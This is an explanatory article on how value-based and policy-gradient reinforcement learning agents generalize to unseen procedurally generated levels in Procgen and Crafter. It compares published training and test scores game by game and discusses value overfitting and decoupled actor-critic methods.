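# How value-based and policy-gradient agents generalize on procedurally generated games, and what this shows about their goals

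## Two ways to train a game-playing agent, and a benchmark of generated levels

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from rewards. It isn't shown the right move, but tries actions, gains or loses points, and adjusts. Researchers usually test agents on video games, and many now prefer games in which a program generates the levels, because they can train an agent on some levels and test it on others it has never seen.

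Most of these agents belong to one of two families. A value-based agent learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run and takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient agent directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Value-based agents have often scored lower on unseen generated levels. An agent can fail on a new level because it lacks the skill to play it or because it skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Whether the choice of family affects the second kind of failure depends on what the two families do differently, and they differ in many ways.

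### States, rewards and values

At each time step the agent finds itself in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, and receives a number, the reward $r$, together with the next state $s'$. One run of the game from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims to maximize the discounted return, the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

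$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

An agent in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, can step left or right. A step left from A runs into a wall, and a coin lies just beyond C. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent always steps right, its return is 10 from C, 9 from B and 8.1 from A. These numbers are the state values $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. In B, the action value is 9 for a step right and 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 for a step left, since the agent then has to walk back. The advantage of an action is the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which in B is 0 for right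 and −1.71 for left.

Always going right is enough to act well in this corridor. A value-based agent can represent that rule only through its value estimates, which depend on how far away the coin is.

### Learning values: DQN and its descendants

Q-learning, the method behind the value-based agents, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

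The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, contains another of the agent's own estimates. Training one estimate towards a later one is called bootstrapping. Suppose every value in the corridor starts at zero and $\alpha$ is 1. The first time the agent reaches the coin, the value of stepping right from C becomes 10. The next time it steps from B to C, the value of that step becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value at A changes only on a later visit. The reward therefore affects earlier estimates one step at a time, and errors in the estimates spread back in the same way.

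A table can hold the values for three squares but not for every possible screen of pixels. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs one value per action. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the bootstrapped target. In the version that became standard, described by Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) in *Rainbow*, the target comes from a copy of the network that is updated only periodically, so the target does not shift with every training update.

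DQN stores its last million transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. Mnih and colleagues argued that this lets each transition serve in many updates, breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and, by mixing old and new behaviour, damps the feedback that arises when the current policy alone decides what the agent sees. The drawback is that much of the data comes from policies the agent has since abandoned. Q-learning can still use this data because it is off-policy, meaning it learns about the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action, whatever policy gathered the data.

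An agent that was greedy from the start might never discover the coin. DQN therefore explores with the epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the highest-valued action otherwise. In the 2013 experiments, $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed at 0.1.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, point out that even unbiased noise in the estimates can change a greedy agent's action when the best two values are close. The best two values are often close. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the values of right and left in square B are 9.9 and about 9.7, so an error of a few per cent is enough to send the agent the wrong way. Noise also makes the target too high on average, because the target uses the largest of several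 noisy estimates.

Two descendants of DQN recur in the experiments on generated levels. QR-DQN, which Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, learns a set of quantiles of the possible returns for each action instead of only their mean, though it still acts on the mean. Rainbow, from Hessel and colleagues, combines six additions to DQN:

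- a correction for the overestimation;
- more frequent replay of surprising transitions;
- a network that splits each value into a part for the state and a part for the action;
- targets that add up several real rewards before they bootstrap;
- distributional learning;
- trainable noise in the network's weights, which takes the place of epsilon-greedy exploration.

### Learning a policy: PPO

A policy-gradient agent has a network that puts out action probabilities. After $N$ steps of play, training updates the network's parameters $\theta$, with $\alpha$ again as the learning rate:

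$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A step along the gradient of the log-probability makes the action taken more likely. The weight $\hat A_t$ scales the step, and a negative weight reverses its direction. In REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest method of this kind, the weight can be the return that followed the action. This works but is noisy, because a good action gets a low weight when the rest of the episode goes badly.

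Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, reduces the noise with a second learned quantity. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, train an estimate $V(s)$ alongside the policy. This value estimate is the critic, the policy is the actor, and an agent that has both is an actor-critic agent. The critic turns raw rewards into estimated advantages. For a single step the estimate is

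$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In the corridor, with correct values, a step left from B gives 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. This is the advantage worked out above, and because it is negative, training makes that step less likely. In practice PPO adds up these terms over a run of steps, giving later terms less weight. Since $V(s_{t+1})$ is itself an estimate, PPO bootstraps too.

Its other device limits how far the policy can move on one batch of data. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO maximizes the average of

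$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, \hat A_t\right)$$

Once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective until the agent has gathered fresh data. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all. The full objective also subtracts the critic's squared error and adds an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. PPO explores by sampling from its policy, and the bonus keeps that policy from settling on one action too early.

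PPO makes a few training passes over each batch of data and then discards it. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Procgen suite of generated games, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) collected 256 steps from each of 64 parallel copies of a game per worker, made three passes over them, and then collected a new batch.

So PPO also learns values, and it relies on them heavily. When agents play from pixels, the actor and the critic usually share most of one network, and the critic's error helps shape the features the actor uses. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier experiments in which agents with two separate networks trained drastically worse and made no progress on many games. They attribute this to the policy's gradients being sparse and noisy, while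 the critic's are dense.

The label "value-based versus policy-gradient" is therefore a little misleading. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) defines the alternative to value-based methods as one that learns a policy in addition to a value function. The usual comparison is between agents that learn only values and agents that learn both values and a policy, whose actor and critic can be inconsistent with each other. It rarely includes pure policy gradient, which is REINFORCE without a critic. PPO also learns a value function, so if value learning by itself ruined generalization, PPO should generalize poorly too.

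### Many differences at once

Anyone who replaces DQN with PPO changes at least five things together.

| | DQN, QR-DQN, Rainbow | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | The return of each action, bootstrapped through a maximum | Action probabilities, weighted by estimated advantage; also the return from each state |
| Use of data | Random batches from a large buffer of old transitions | A few passes over fresh data, then none |
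| Exploration | Random actions at a set rate, or noise in the weights | Samples from the policy, which an entropy bonus keeps spread out |
| Choice of action in a test | The highest estimate, sometimes with a few random actions | Usually a sample from the policy |
| Policy and value | One set of outputs does both jobs | Separate outputs, usually on a shared network |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) audited the released code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, nine of them without an explicit choice at evaluation. Two of the projects also had their own value-based agents, which acted greedily or took a random action 5 per cent of the time.

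The rule an agent uses to choose actions at test time can change its score a great deal. Keshari tested each trained PPO agent twice on the same unseen levels without changing the network, once sampling its actions and once always taking the most probable one (greedy choice). In Miner, a digging game, the agent scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with greedy choice, which is below the 1.17 scored by purely random play. In FruitBot, greedy choice scored higher, with 25.79 against 22.89 for sampling. The greedy agent may have done so badly in Miner because a deterministic agent that gets stuck keeps repeating its mistake, while a little randomness would eventually free it. These agents had only 8 million steps of training and were weaker than the usual baselines, so their policies were probably more random than those of fully trained agents, and the effect may shrink with longer training.

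The agents' settings also differ. Cobbe and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 for PPO and 0.99 for Rainbow, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value for PPO and 37 per cent for Rainbow. In *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation* (2022), Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues observe that many methods for generalization build on on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from their current behaviour, while off-policy methods have had less attention. They also found that some popular improvements to DQN on Atari do not carry over to Procgen. Because the agents differ in so many ways, a difference in score alone can't show which feature produced it, and researchers need experiments that change one feature and hold the rest fixed.

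### Procgen and Crafter

Most of those experiments used Procgen. Its 16 games include CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the far right of each level; Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese; and Heist, in which the player collects coloured keys to reach a gem. All 16 games show the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and offer the same 15 actions, although Keshari measured eight of the games and found that only 4 to 11 of the actions differ in effect. A whole number called the seed determines each level's layout, artwork and object placement. A range of seeds defines a training set, and new seeds give new levels of the same game.

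Cobbe and colleagues built the suite because they suspected that agents on older benchmarks were memorizing. To test this, they trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, much as an Atari game presents them. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests on random sequences of levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general. Agents trained on random levels generalized better, though they still overfitted small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels before they scored as well on new levels as on those they had trained on.

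The benchmark has two protocols, easy and hard. In easy mode, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about three hours on one graphics processor. In hard mode, it trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours. The number 500 was chosen because it is near the point where agents begin to generalize, which leaves room for better methods to improve on the results. In both modes, the agent is then tested on the full distribution of levels without further training. The test return is the average reward per episode on levels outside the training set. For example, Raileanu and Fergus trained on seeds 1 to 200 and tested on any seed the computer could produce.

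Easy mode is still used, for example in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which follows its protocol and explicitly excludes the training levels from the test. But the protocol is a convention, and papers depart from it. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the 500 hard levels but trains for 50 million steps, a quarter of the recommended number, on eight of the games. Scores from different papers need to be checked for such differences before they are compared.

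Because the games pay on different scales, researchers normalize each return $R$ before averaging:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The two constants are fixed for each game and mode. In CoinRun they are 5 and 10, so an agent that averages 7.5 has a normalized score of 0.5. The lower constant is the return of an agent trained with its view of the screen masked. Random play in easy CoinRun falls below it, with a normalized score of −0.34 by Keshari's measurement. For most games the upper constant is the highest possible return. StarPilot and FruitBot had no obvious practical maximum, so Cobbe and colleagues used the score that PPO reached after 8 billion steps. A normalized score of 1 in those two games therefore means matching that PPO result.

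*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presents Crafter, a single Minecraft-style survival game that generates a new two-dimensional world for every episode. An agent's score is the geometric mean of its success rates on 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, over one million steps. Crafter has no separate test levels, so the score reflects how fast an agent learns across new worlds and cannot measure any gap in performance between old levels and new ones.

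## Failing to learn and failing to generalize

A claim that value-based agents "generalize worse" than PPO can be based on the test return, the training return (the average score on the levels the agent practised on), or the generalization gap (the training return minus the test return). An agent can look good on one measure and bad on another, so it matters which one a comparison uses.

An agent that presses buttons at random can't play the game, but its generalization gap is zero, apart from luck. Its choices don't depend on the training levels, and the same generator produces the training and test levels, so it scores the same on both. Jiang and colleagues use this example to explain why the gap means little unless the training return is good. They rank agents by test return after a fixed number of training steps. This avoids rewarding agents that fail to learn, but one can't tell from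 a low test return alone whether an agent never learned to play or learned to play only its 200 training levels.

Telling these failures apart requires both the training return and the test return. An agent with a low training return has failed to learn, while one with a high training return and a low test return has learned a skill but failed to generalize it. The fairest test of transfer compares agents that do equally well on their training levels, and the published scores allow a few such comparisons.

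### Rainbow and PPO with unlimited levels

Cobbe and colleagues compared the two families in the paper that introduced Procgen. They trained Rainbow and PPO for 200 million steps on the full distribution of hard levels and scored them on that same distribution. Without a held-out set, they could not measure a generalization gap. The experiment shows how well each agent learns when the levels keep changing, not how well it transfers skills from a fixed set of levels.

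Learning of this kind still requires some generalization, because an agent that rarely meets the same level twice improves only if what it learns on one level helps it on others. In many games, PPO's training return rose once the training set grew past a certain size, although one might expect more levels to be harder to learn. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum in the range of levels, which helps an agent that can generalize across its training set.

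Rainbow learned almost nothing with its default settings, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the variety of levels made its gradients too noisy. They then ran eight parallel workers that shared one set of network weights and averaged their gradients, and Rainbow improved greatly. To save time, they also made the batches 16 times larger, updated the network a sixteenth as often and quadrupled the learning rate. These changes didn't hurt the scores.

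Even after this repair, PPO performed much more consistently than Rainbow across the 16 games, although Rainbow did significantly better in several of them. Cobbe and colleagues could not diagnose the instability behind Rainbow's low scores in the other games. The comparison used three runs per agent, and PPO's settings had been tuned for Procgen.

Network architecture does not confound the comparison, because both agents used the same large convolutional network, known as IMPALA. In a separate experiment, PPO almost completely failed to train with the smaller network usually used for Atari agents. A DQN agent that kept its usual Atari network might therefore fail on Procgen for reasons unrelated to learning values.

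A poor score for Rainbow may also be partly due to its components, which researchers had selected on Atari. *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation* finds that some of DQN's Atari improvements do not carry over to Procgen, and concludes that part of the research on DQN has overfitted to tasks with little diversity. Jiang and colleagues, who adapted their settings from this study, cite it for the finding that one of Rainbow's components, prioritized replay, which replays surprising transitions more often, is ineffective on generated levels.

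### A small gap after little learning

Kopping's master's thesis, *Performance Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for the ProGen Benchmark* (2022), compared PPO, REINFORCE and two implementations of DQN. It is one of the few comparisons to include a pure policy-gradient agent. Unlike Cobbe and colleagues, Kopping trained the agents on a finite set of levels and tested them on new ones. All four agents used the IMPALA network architecture, and each ran three times per game.

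PPO had the highest training return in every game except Plunder, where REINFORCE did about as well. Yet according to the abstract, REINFORCE and one of the DQN agents generalized best. The thesis defines "generalization performance" as training return minus evaluation return, which is the generalization gap, and by this measure the agents that had learned least ranked best.

REINFORCE and the DQN agent with the favourable gap had learned little, judging by the normalization floor, which is the score of an agent trained with its view of the screen masked. PPO reached this floor in all 16 games. REINFORCE never clearly exceeded it in training, and the DQN agent reached it only in FruitBot. Kopping acknowledges that an agent that scores next to nothing can't lose much on new levels, and that PPO still had the higher scores in the evaluation.

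Training was also very short. Agents had 3 million steps in easy mode and 12 million in hard mode, which are 12 and 6 per cent of the recommended numbers. PPO used settings that Cobbe and colleagues had tuned for it, and REINFORCE used the same ones. Kopping tuned DQN on four games, one setting at a time, and chose a learning rate of 0.000005 and a buffer of 50,000 transitions. The value-based agents of Jiang and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher and a buffer 20 times larger. One would expect Kopping's smaller values to slow learning.

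The two DQN agents used the same algorithm and settings, but in CaveFlyer, Climber and CoinRun one improved during training while the other got worse. If details of the code can cause such a difference, a difference between one DQN agent and one PPO agent is weak evidence about value-based and policy-gradient methods in general.

REINFORCE learns no value function, yet it did about as badly as DQN. The runs were short and used borrowed settings, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that policy gradients alone are enough for good scores on Procgen. PPO's advantage may come from its critic, its clipping or its tuning.

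### EDE and PPO, game by game

Jiang and colleagues got much better results with a value-based agent. Their agent, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), builds on QR-DQN and favours actions whose value its output heads disagree about. They trained it under the standard easy protocol and ran it five times on each game. Its median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was more than twice as high. Both agents are value-based, so test scores vary widely within that family.

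Their per-game results include both training and test returns. The table below compares EDE with PPO and orders the games by EDE's normalized lead on new levels, from largest to smallest. The last column is the normalization floor in easy mode.

| Game | EDE, training | EDE, test | PPO, training | PPO, test | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 15.9 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| BigFish | 27.5 | 22.1 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 1 |
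| StarPilot | 46.9 | 49.6 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| CaveFlyer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Leaper | 9.0 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3 |
| BossFight | 10.6 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Ninja | 9.1 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Climber | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Plunder | 8.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| FruitBot | 27.7 | 25.7 | 28.8 | 26.2 | −1.5 |
| Jumper | 9.0 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 3 |
| Chaser | 2.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
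| Heist | 7.2 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| CoinRun | 6.6 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 5 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Miner | 1.1 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.5 |

EDE has a higher training return than PPO in 11 of the 16 games, though only by 0.1 in Heist, and a higher test return in eight. Averaged over all 16 games, EDE's normalized score is 0.58 in training and 0.34 in testing, compared with 0.52 and 0.31 for PPO. The average gap between training and test scores is 0.24 for EDE and 0.22 for PPO. The two agents barely differ on these averages, but they differ a great deal in individual games, and for different reasons.

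In Miner, EDE fails to learn. Its training return of 1.1 is below the floor and close to the 1.17 that Keshari measured for random play. The drop to 0.7 at test doesn't measure transfer, because EDE had hardly any skill to transfer. Judged only by the gap between training and test returns, EDE would beat PPO, with a gap of 0.4 against 3.3.

Greedy action choice might partly explain EDE's low score, since it also ruined the score of Keshari's PPO agent in Miner. But the agent that Chen and colleagues presented in 2026 is also value-based, and it scored 6.1 on new Miner levels with exploration turned off, so neither value learning nor greedy choice has to produce a score like EDE's.

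EDE's failure to learn is milder in CoinRun. The game gives 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward, so EDE's returns mean that it reached the coin on about two thirds of both training and new levels. PPO reached it on 94 per cent of its training levels and 86 per cent of new ones. PPO is clearly the better player on new levels, even though it has a small generalization gap and EDE has none.

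In Heist, both agents learn the training levels but fail to generalize. They collect about 7 points on those levels, but on new levels EDE falls to 1.5 and PPO to 2.5. EDE's one-point deficit is larger than the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 for EDE and 0.6 for PPO. Both agents score below the floor of 3.5, the score of an agent that can't see the screen. This is perhaps because blind wandering sometimes leads to the gem, while an agent that misreads the maze keeps walking into the same wall.

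Both failures occur in Maze. EDE scores barely above the floor in training and below it in the test, while PPO scores well in training but only just above the floor in the test. Each agent keeps about 60 per cent of its raw training return on new levels, so EDE's lower test score seems to mostly reflect its lower training score.

Jiang and colleagues group Chaser, Maze, Heist and Miner as games that require both generalization and long-horizon planning and remain hard for value-based agents. But their training scores show different failures within the group. EDE learned the training levels of Heist as well as PPO did but played poorly on new ones, whereas it never learned Miner or Chaser properly even in training. A remedy for overfitting could therefore help in Heist but would do almost nothing in Miner.

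On Dodgeball, the value-based agent EDE does better than the policy-gradient agents, which reverses the usual order. EDE scores 15.9 in training and 13.3 on new levels, while PPO scores only 5.3 in training and close to the minimum on new levels. None of the seven policy-gradient agents in the published results exceeds 4.2 on new levels. Anyone who compared the two families on this game alone would conclude that policy-gradient agents are the ones that can't generalize.

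### How far to trust these scores

Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on BigFish and used the same settings in every game. The PPO scores in the table come from earlier work by Raileanu and Fergus, as do the published scores for IDAAC, a descendant of PPO that they designed to generalize better and tuned separately for each game. The columns therefore differ in code and amount of tuning, and each average is over five runs.

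How EDE compares with IDAAC depends heavily on which IDAAC scores are used. On the borrowed scores, which come from per-game tuning, IDAAC averages a normalized 0.50 on new levels, compared with 0.34 for EDE. In their main comparison, Jiang and colleagues ran every algorithm themselves, and EDE roughly matched IDAAC on the mean and beat it on the median and the interquartile mean. They based their claim that EDE was the first value-based agent to reach the state of the art on Procgen on those results. The claim doesn't hold for the mean when EDE is compared with the borrowed scores.

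Two games show how much policy-gradient agents differ from one another. On new levels of Plunder, PPO scores 5.2 and IDAAC 23.3, while the value-based EDE scores 4.9. In BigFish, EDE leads PPO by a wide margin, but its lead over IDAAC, which scores 18.5, is much smaller. Jiang and colleagues also tuned EDE on BigFish. If EDE were compared only with plain PPO, its advantage in BigFish would be attributed to value-based learning, even though methods derived from PPO mostly share it.

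### Agents with equal training returns

In most games, EDE and PPO reach different training returns, so their test returns reflect both how well they learned and how well that learning transferred. Two stronger descendants of PPO, IDAAC and phasic policy gradient (PPG), allow a better comparison because their training returns were fairly close to EDE's in five games. The table shows each agent's training return followed by its test return.

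| Game | EDE | PPG | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BossFight | 10.6, then 10.0 | 11.1, then 10.3 | 10.4, then 9.8 |
| Climber | 10.0, then 5.7 | 10.2, then 2.8 | 10.2, then 8.3 |
| Jumper | 9.0, then 5.7 | 8.7, then 5.9 | 8.7, then 6.3 |
| Leaper | 9.0, then 6.4 | 9.3, then 8.5 | 8.3, then 7.7 |
| Ninja | 9.1, then 6.1 | 8.9, then 6.6 | 8.9, then 6.8 |

EDE is the agent that transfers worst in Jumper, Leaper and Ninja, although the difference from PPG in Jumper is tiny. EDE also loses more than PPG in Heist, where it drops from 7.2 to 1.5 and PPG drops from 7.4 to 2.8. In BossFight, no agent loses much. In Climber, EDE falls between two policy-gradient agents that differ from each other by 5.5 points.

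This is the best evidence in the published scores that a value-based agent can learn its training levels as well as a policy-gradient agent and still do worse on new ones. The effect appears in several games but is mostly modest. The evidence comes from only one value-based agent, and IDAAC is a demanding comparison because it was designed to generalize and because of how it was tuned. The Climber result is a reason not to assume that all policy-gradient agents transfer well.

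Jiang and colleagues also compared training and test returns across seven PPO-based agents. In many games, agents with higher training returns also had higher test returns. They concluded that the main bottleneck on Procgen is learning the training levels, since even the best agents score far below the maximum on them. They expected value-based agents to show a different pattern. EDE's results in Climber, Jumper and Ninja fit that expectation. It learned the training levels better than PPO in all three games, but its scores on new levels were within 0.2 points of PPO's.

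### One level at a time

Jiang and colleagues ruled out slow learning on individual levels as a major reason that value-based agents learn less from their training levels than policy-gradient agents do. Small delays on each of 200 levels could have added up to a large deficit, so they trained DQN and PPO on a single level from each game. Averaged over ten games, the two performed about equally, and DQN usually needed slightly fewer steps.

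The ten games were those in which both agents scored above 0.5, and the average covers three runs. This selection leaves out any game in which PPO learned its level and DQN did not, which is the kind of game that would support the idea under test. There can be legitimate reasons to drop games, however, because a single level can be harder to learn than a varied collection that includes some easy ones. In each of eight games, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on one difficult level for 200 million steps. PPO scored zero on all eight because an untrained agent almost never reaches a reward by chance on those levels.

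With that reservation, DQN can learn one level about as fast as PPO in at least ten games. It struggles when one network has to learn many levels at once, which is consistent with Rainbow's instability on the full distribution. The results from these ten games don't show whether the same is true in games such as Miner, where EDE failed to learn.

### Value-based agents in 2026

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a value-based agent that beat PPO's average on new Procgen levels. It combines 16 quantile networks and bounds the bootstrapped targets. After a rewarded action, it computes the target without assuming that the agent will repeat that action. It also resets network layers in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest. It explores with the ordinary epsilon-greedy rule. Under the easy protocol, its mean normalized test score was 0.40, against 0.33 for PPO, and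 its interquartile mean was 0.39, against 0.27.

The value-based agent's lead in mean score depends on how the mean is calculated. Normalizing the same paper's per-game scores with the easy-mode constants from Cobbe and colleagues gives averages of 0.34 for the value-based agent and 0.33 for PPO. If scores below the floor count as zero, the value-based agent's average rises to 0.40, because it scores below the floor in Maze and Heist, and PPO's rises to 0.34. On either calculation, the value-based agent at least matches plain PPO but stays well below IDAAC, whose scores published in 2021 average 0.50.

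The pattern of results across games is more informative than the average. The next table compares test returns from the two studies, each with its own PPO baseline.

| Game | EDE | Agent of Chen and colleagues | PPO, beside EDE | PPO, beside the 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 13.3 | 16.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| BigFish | 22.1 | 18.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| StarPilot | 49.6 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 25.0 |
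| Miner | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Chaser | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| CoinRun | 6.7 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Maze | 3.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Except in Miner, the two value-based agents succeed and fail in the same games, even though they explore differently. Both are far ahead of PPO in Dodgeball, BigFish and StarPilot, and behind it in Chaser, CoinRun, Maze and Heist. So close a match is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two agents share many features, including quantile learning, several value estimates per action and a discount factor of 0.99, so the cause may not be common to all value-based agents.

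Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in the games' rewards. In their account, BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot give frequent rewards, which suits an agent with stable value estimates, while Chaser, Heist and Maze give sparse rewards and require the agent to connect an action with a much later result. The value-based agents' lower discount factor would make this harder.

The explanation fits only some of the games. Chaser gives a small reward for every orb the player collects, so its rewards aren't sparse, yet both agents do badly in it. Kopping classifies CoinRun, Heist, Jumper, Leaper, Maze and Ninja as games that give a reward only at the end of a level. EDE's training return in Jumper, Leaper and Ninja was about 9 out of a possible 10, higher than PPO's in each. A distant reward evidently doesn't prevent learning in those three games, although it may still make longer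 or more complicated levels harder.

The weak results in CoinRun, Maze and Heist matter beyond the benchmark because researchers built their best-known tests of whether agents learn the wrong goal from these games. In CoinRun and Maze, EDE was already far behind PPO on the training levels. In Heist, it learned the training levels as well as PPO did, but its performance dropped more on new levels.

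## Not knowing which level one is in

The first screen of a new level doesn't show an agent how long the level is or what lies further on. Some researchers think this missing information partly explains why value-based and policy-gradient agents generalize differently. It may make value estimates less accurate, and value-based agents have only those estimates to act on. It may also make it risky to always pick the same action on the same screen, as value-based agents usually do.

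### Two Ninja levels that open alike

Raileanu and Fergus illustrate the trouble with values using two levels of Ninja, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that always lies to the right. The opening screens differ only in their backgrounds and wall colours, and the agent should move right in both. But a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value of the opening screen is $10 \times 0.99^{24}$, or about 7.9, in the first level and $10 \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 6.1, in the second.

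A network can predict both numbers only by using some detail that distinguishes the levels, such as the black background of the first and the blue background of the second. But a black background doesn't make a level short, so on a new level it will raise the estimate whether or not the level is short. This is value overfitting, which means predicting returns from features that identify a training level but don't affect which action is right.

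A wrong value doesn't always lead to a wrong action. Suppose a network ignores the background and predicts the average of the two values, about 6.95, for moving right. Standing still for one step delays the reward and multiplies the value by 0.99, so the estimate for standing still is about 6.88, and a greedy agent still correctly moves right. But if the network fits each level, its estimates contain a part that depends on the background and varies by almost two points, while a wasted step lowers the value by less than 0.1. If that part is off by slightly different amounts for different actions on a new level, the wrong action can get the highest estimate.

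The gap between the two values depends on the discount factor. Raileanu and Fergus trained their agents with a factor of 0.999, which gives values of 9.76 and 9.51. Jiang and colleagues trained their value-based agents with 0.99, so the values those agents had to fit varied more between levels. If value overfitting hurts these agents more than it hurts PPO, this may be partly due to the discount factor rather than the type of agent.

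Raileanu and Fergus found signs of memorized values in trained PPO agents. The value estimate of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during a Ninja episode, as if it tracked the number of steps remaining, which the screen doesn't show. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't follow this pattern. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, the estimates for the opening screens of 200 training levels also varied less when the agent had trained on more levels.

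Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on six training sets of between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels had larger value errors at the end of training and higher scores on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus take this as support for their claim that learning accurate values can worsen generalization. The support is weak because the number of levels affects both value error and score. A larger set is harder to memorize and gives the policy more to learn from.

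### Keeping memorized values out of the policy

All of this evidence comes from PPO, so value overfitting also occurs in actor-critic agents. But these agents need the critic only during training, so a critic that has memorized every background does no harm at test time unless its features also feed the policy. They do in ordinary PPO, because the actor and critic share most of a network and the actor relies on the critic's gradients to learn useful features.

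Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the actor a substitute task. Their decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC) trains a value network on its own, while the policy network learns to predict advantages as well as to choose actions. The policy network maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S_\pi - \alpha_a L_A$$

Here $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective, $S_\pi$ is the entropy bonus, and $L_A$ is the squared error of the predicted advantages. The two coefficients weight the last two terms. Advantages depend much less on the length of a level than values do. In the Ninja example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stands still for one step loses about 0.08 points in the short level and 0.06 in the long one, while the values of the two levels differ by 1.8.

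IDAAC, the stronger version, adds a small network called a discriminator, which takes the policy network's features for two screens from the same episode and predicts which screen came first. Training pushes the policy network towards features that make this order hard to predict, so that they carry little information about how much of the level remains.

Phasic policy gradient (PPG) separates policy and value learning less strictly. Moon, Lee and Song (2022) describe its two alternating phases in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, separate policy and value networks learn from fresh data. After 32 rounds, an auxiliary phase trains an extra value output on the policy network with all the stored data, while a penalty keeps the action probabilities close to what they were. Value learning therefore shapes the policy network's features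 only during the auxiliary phase.

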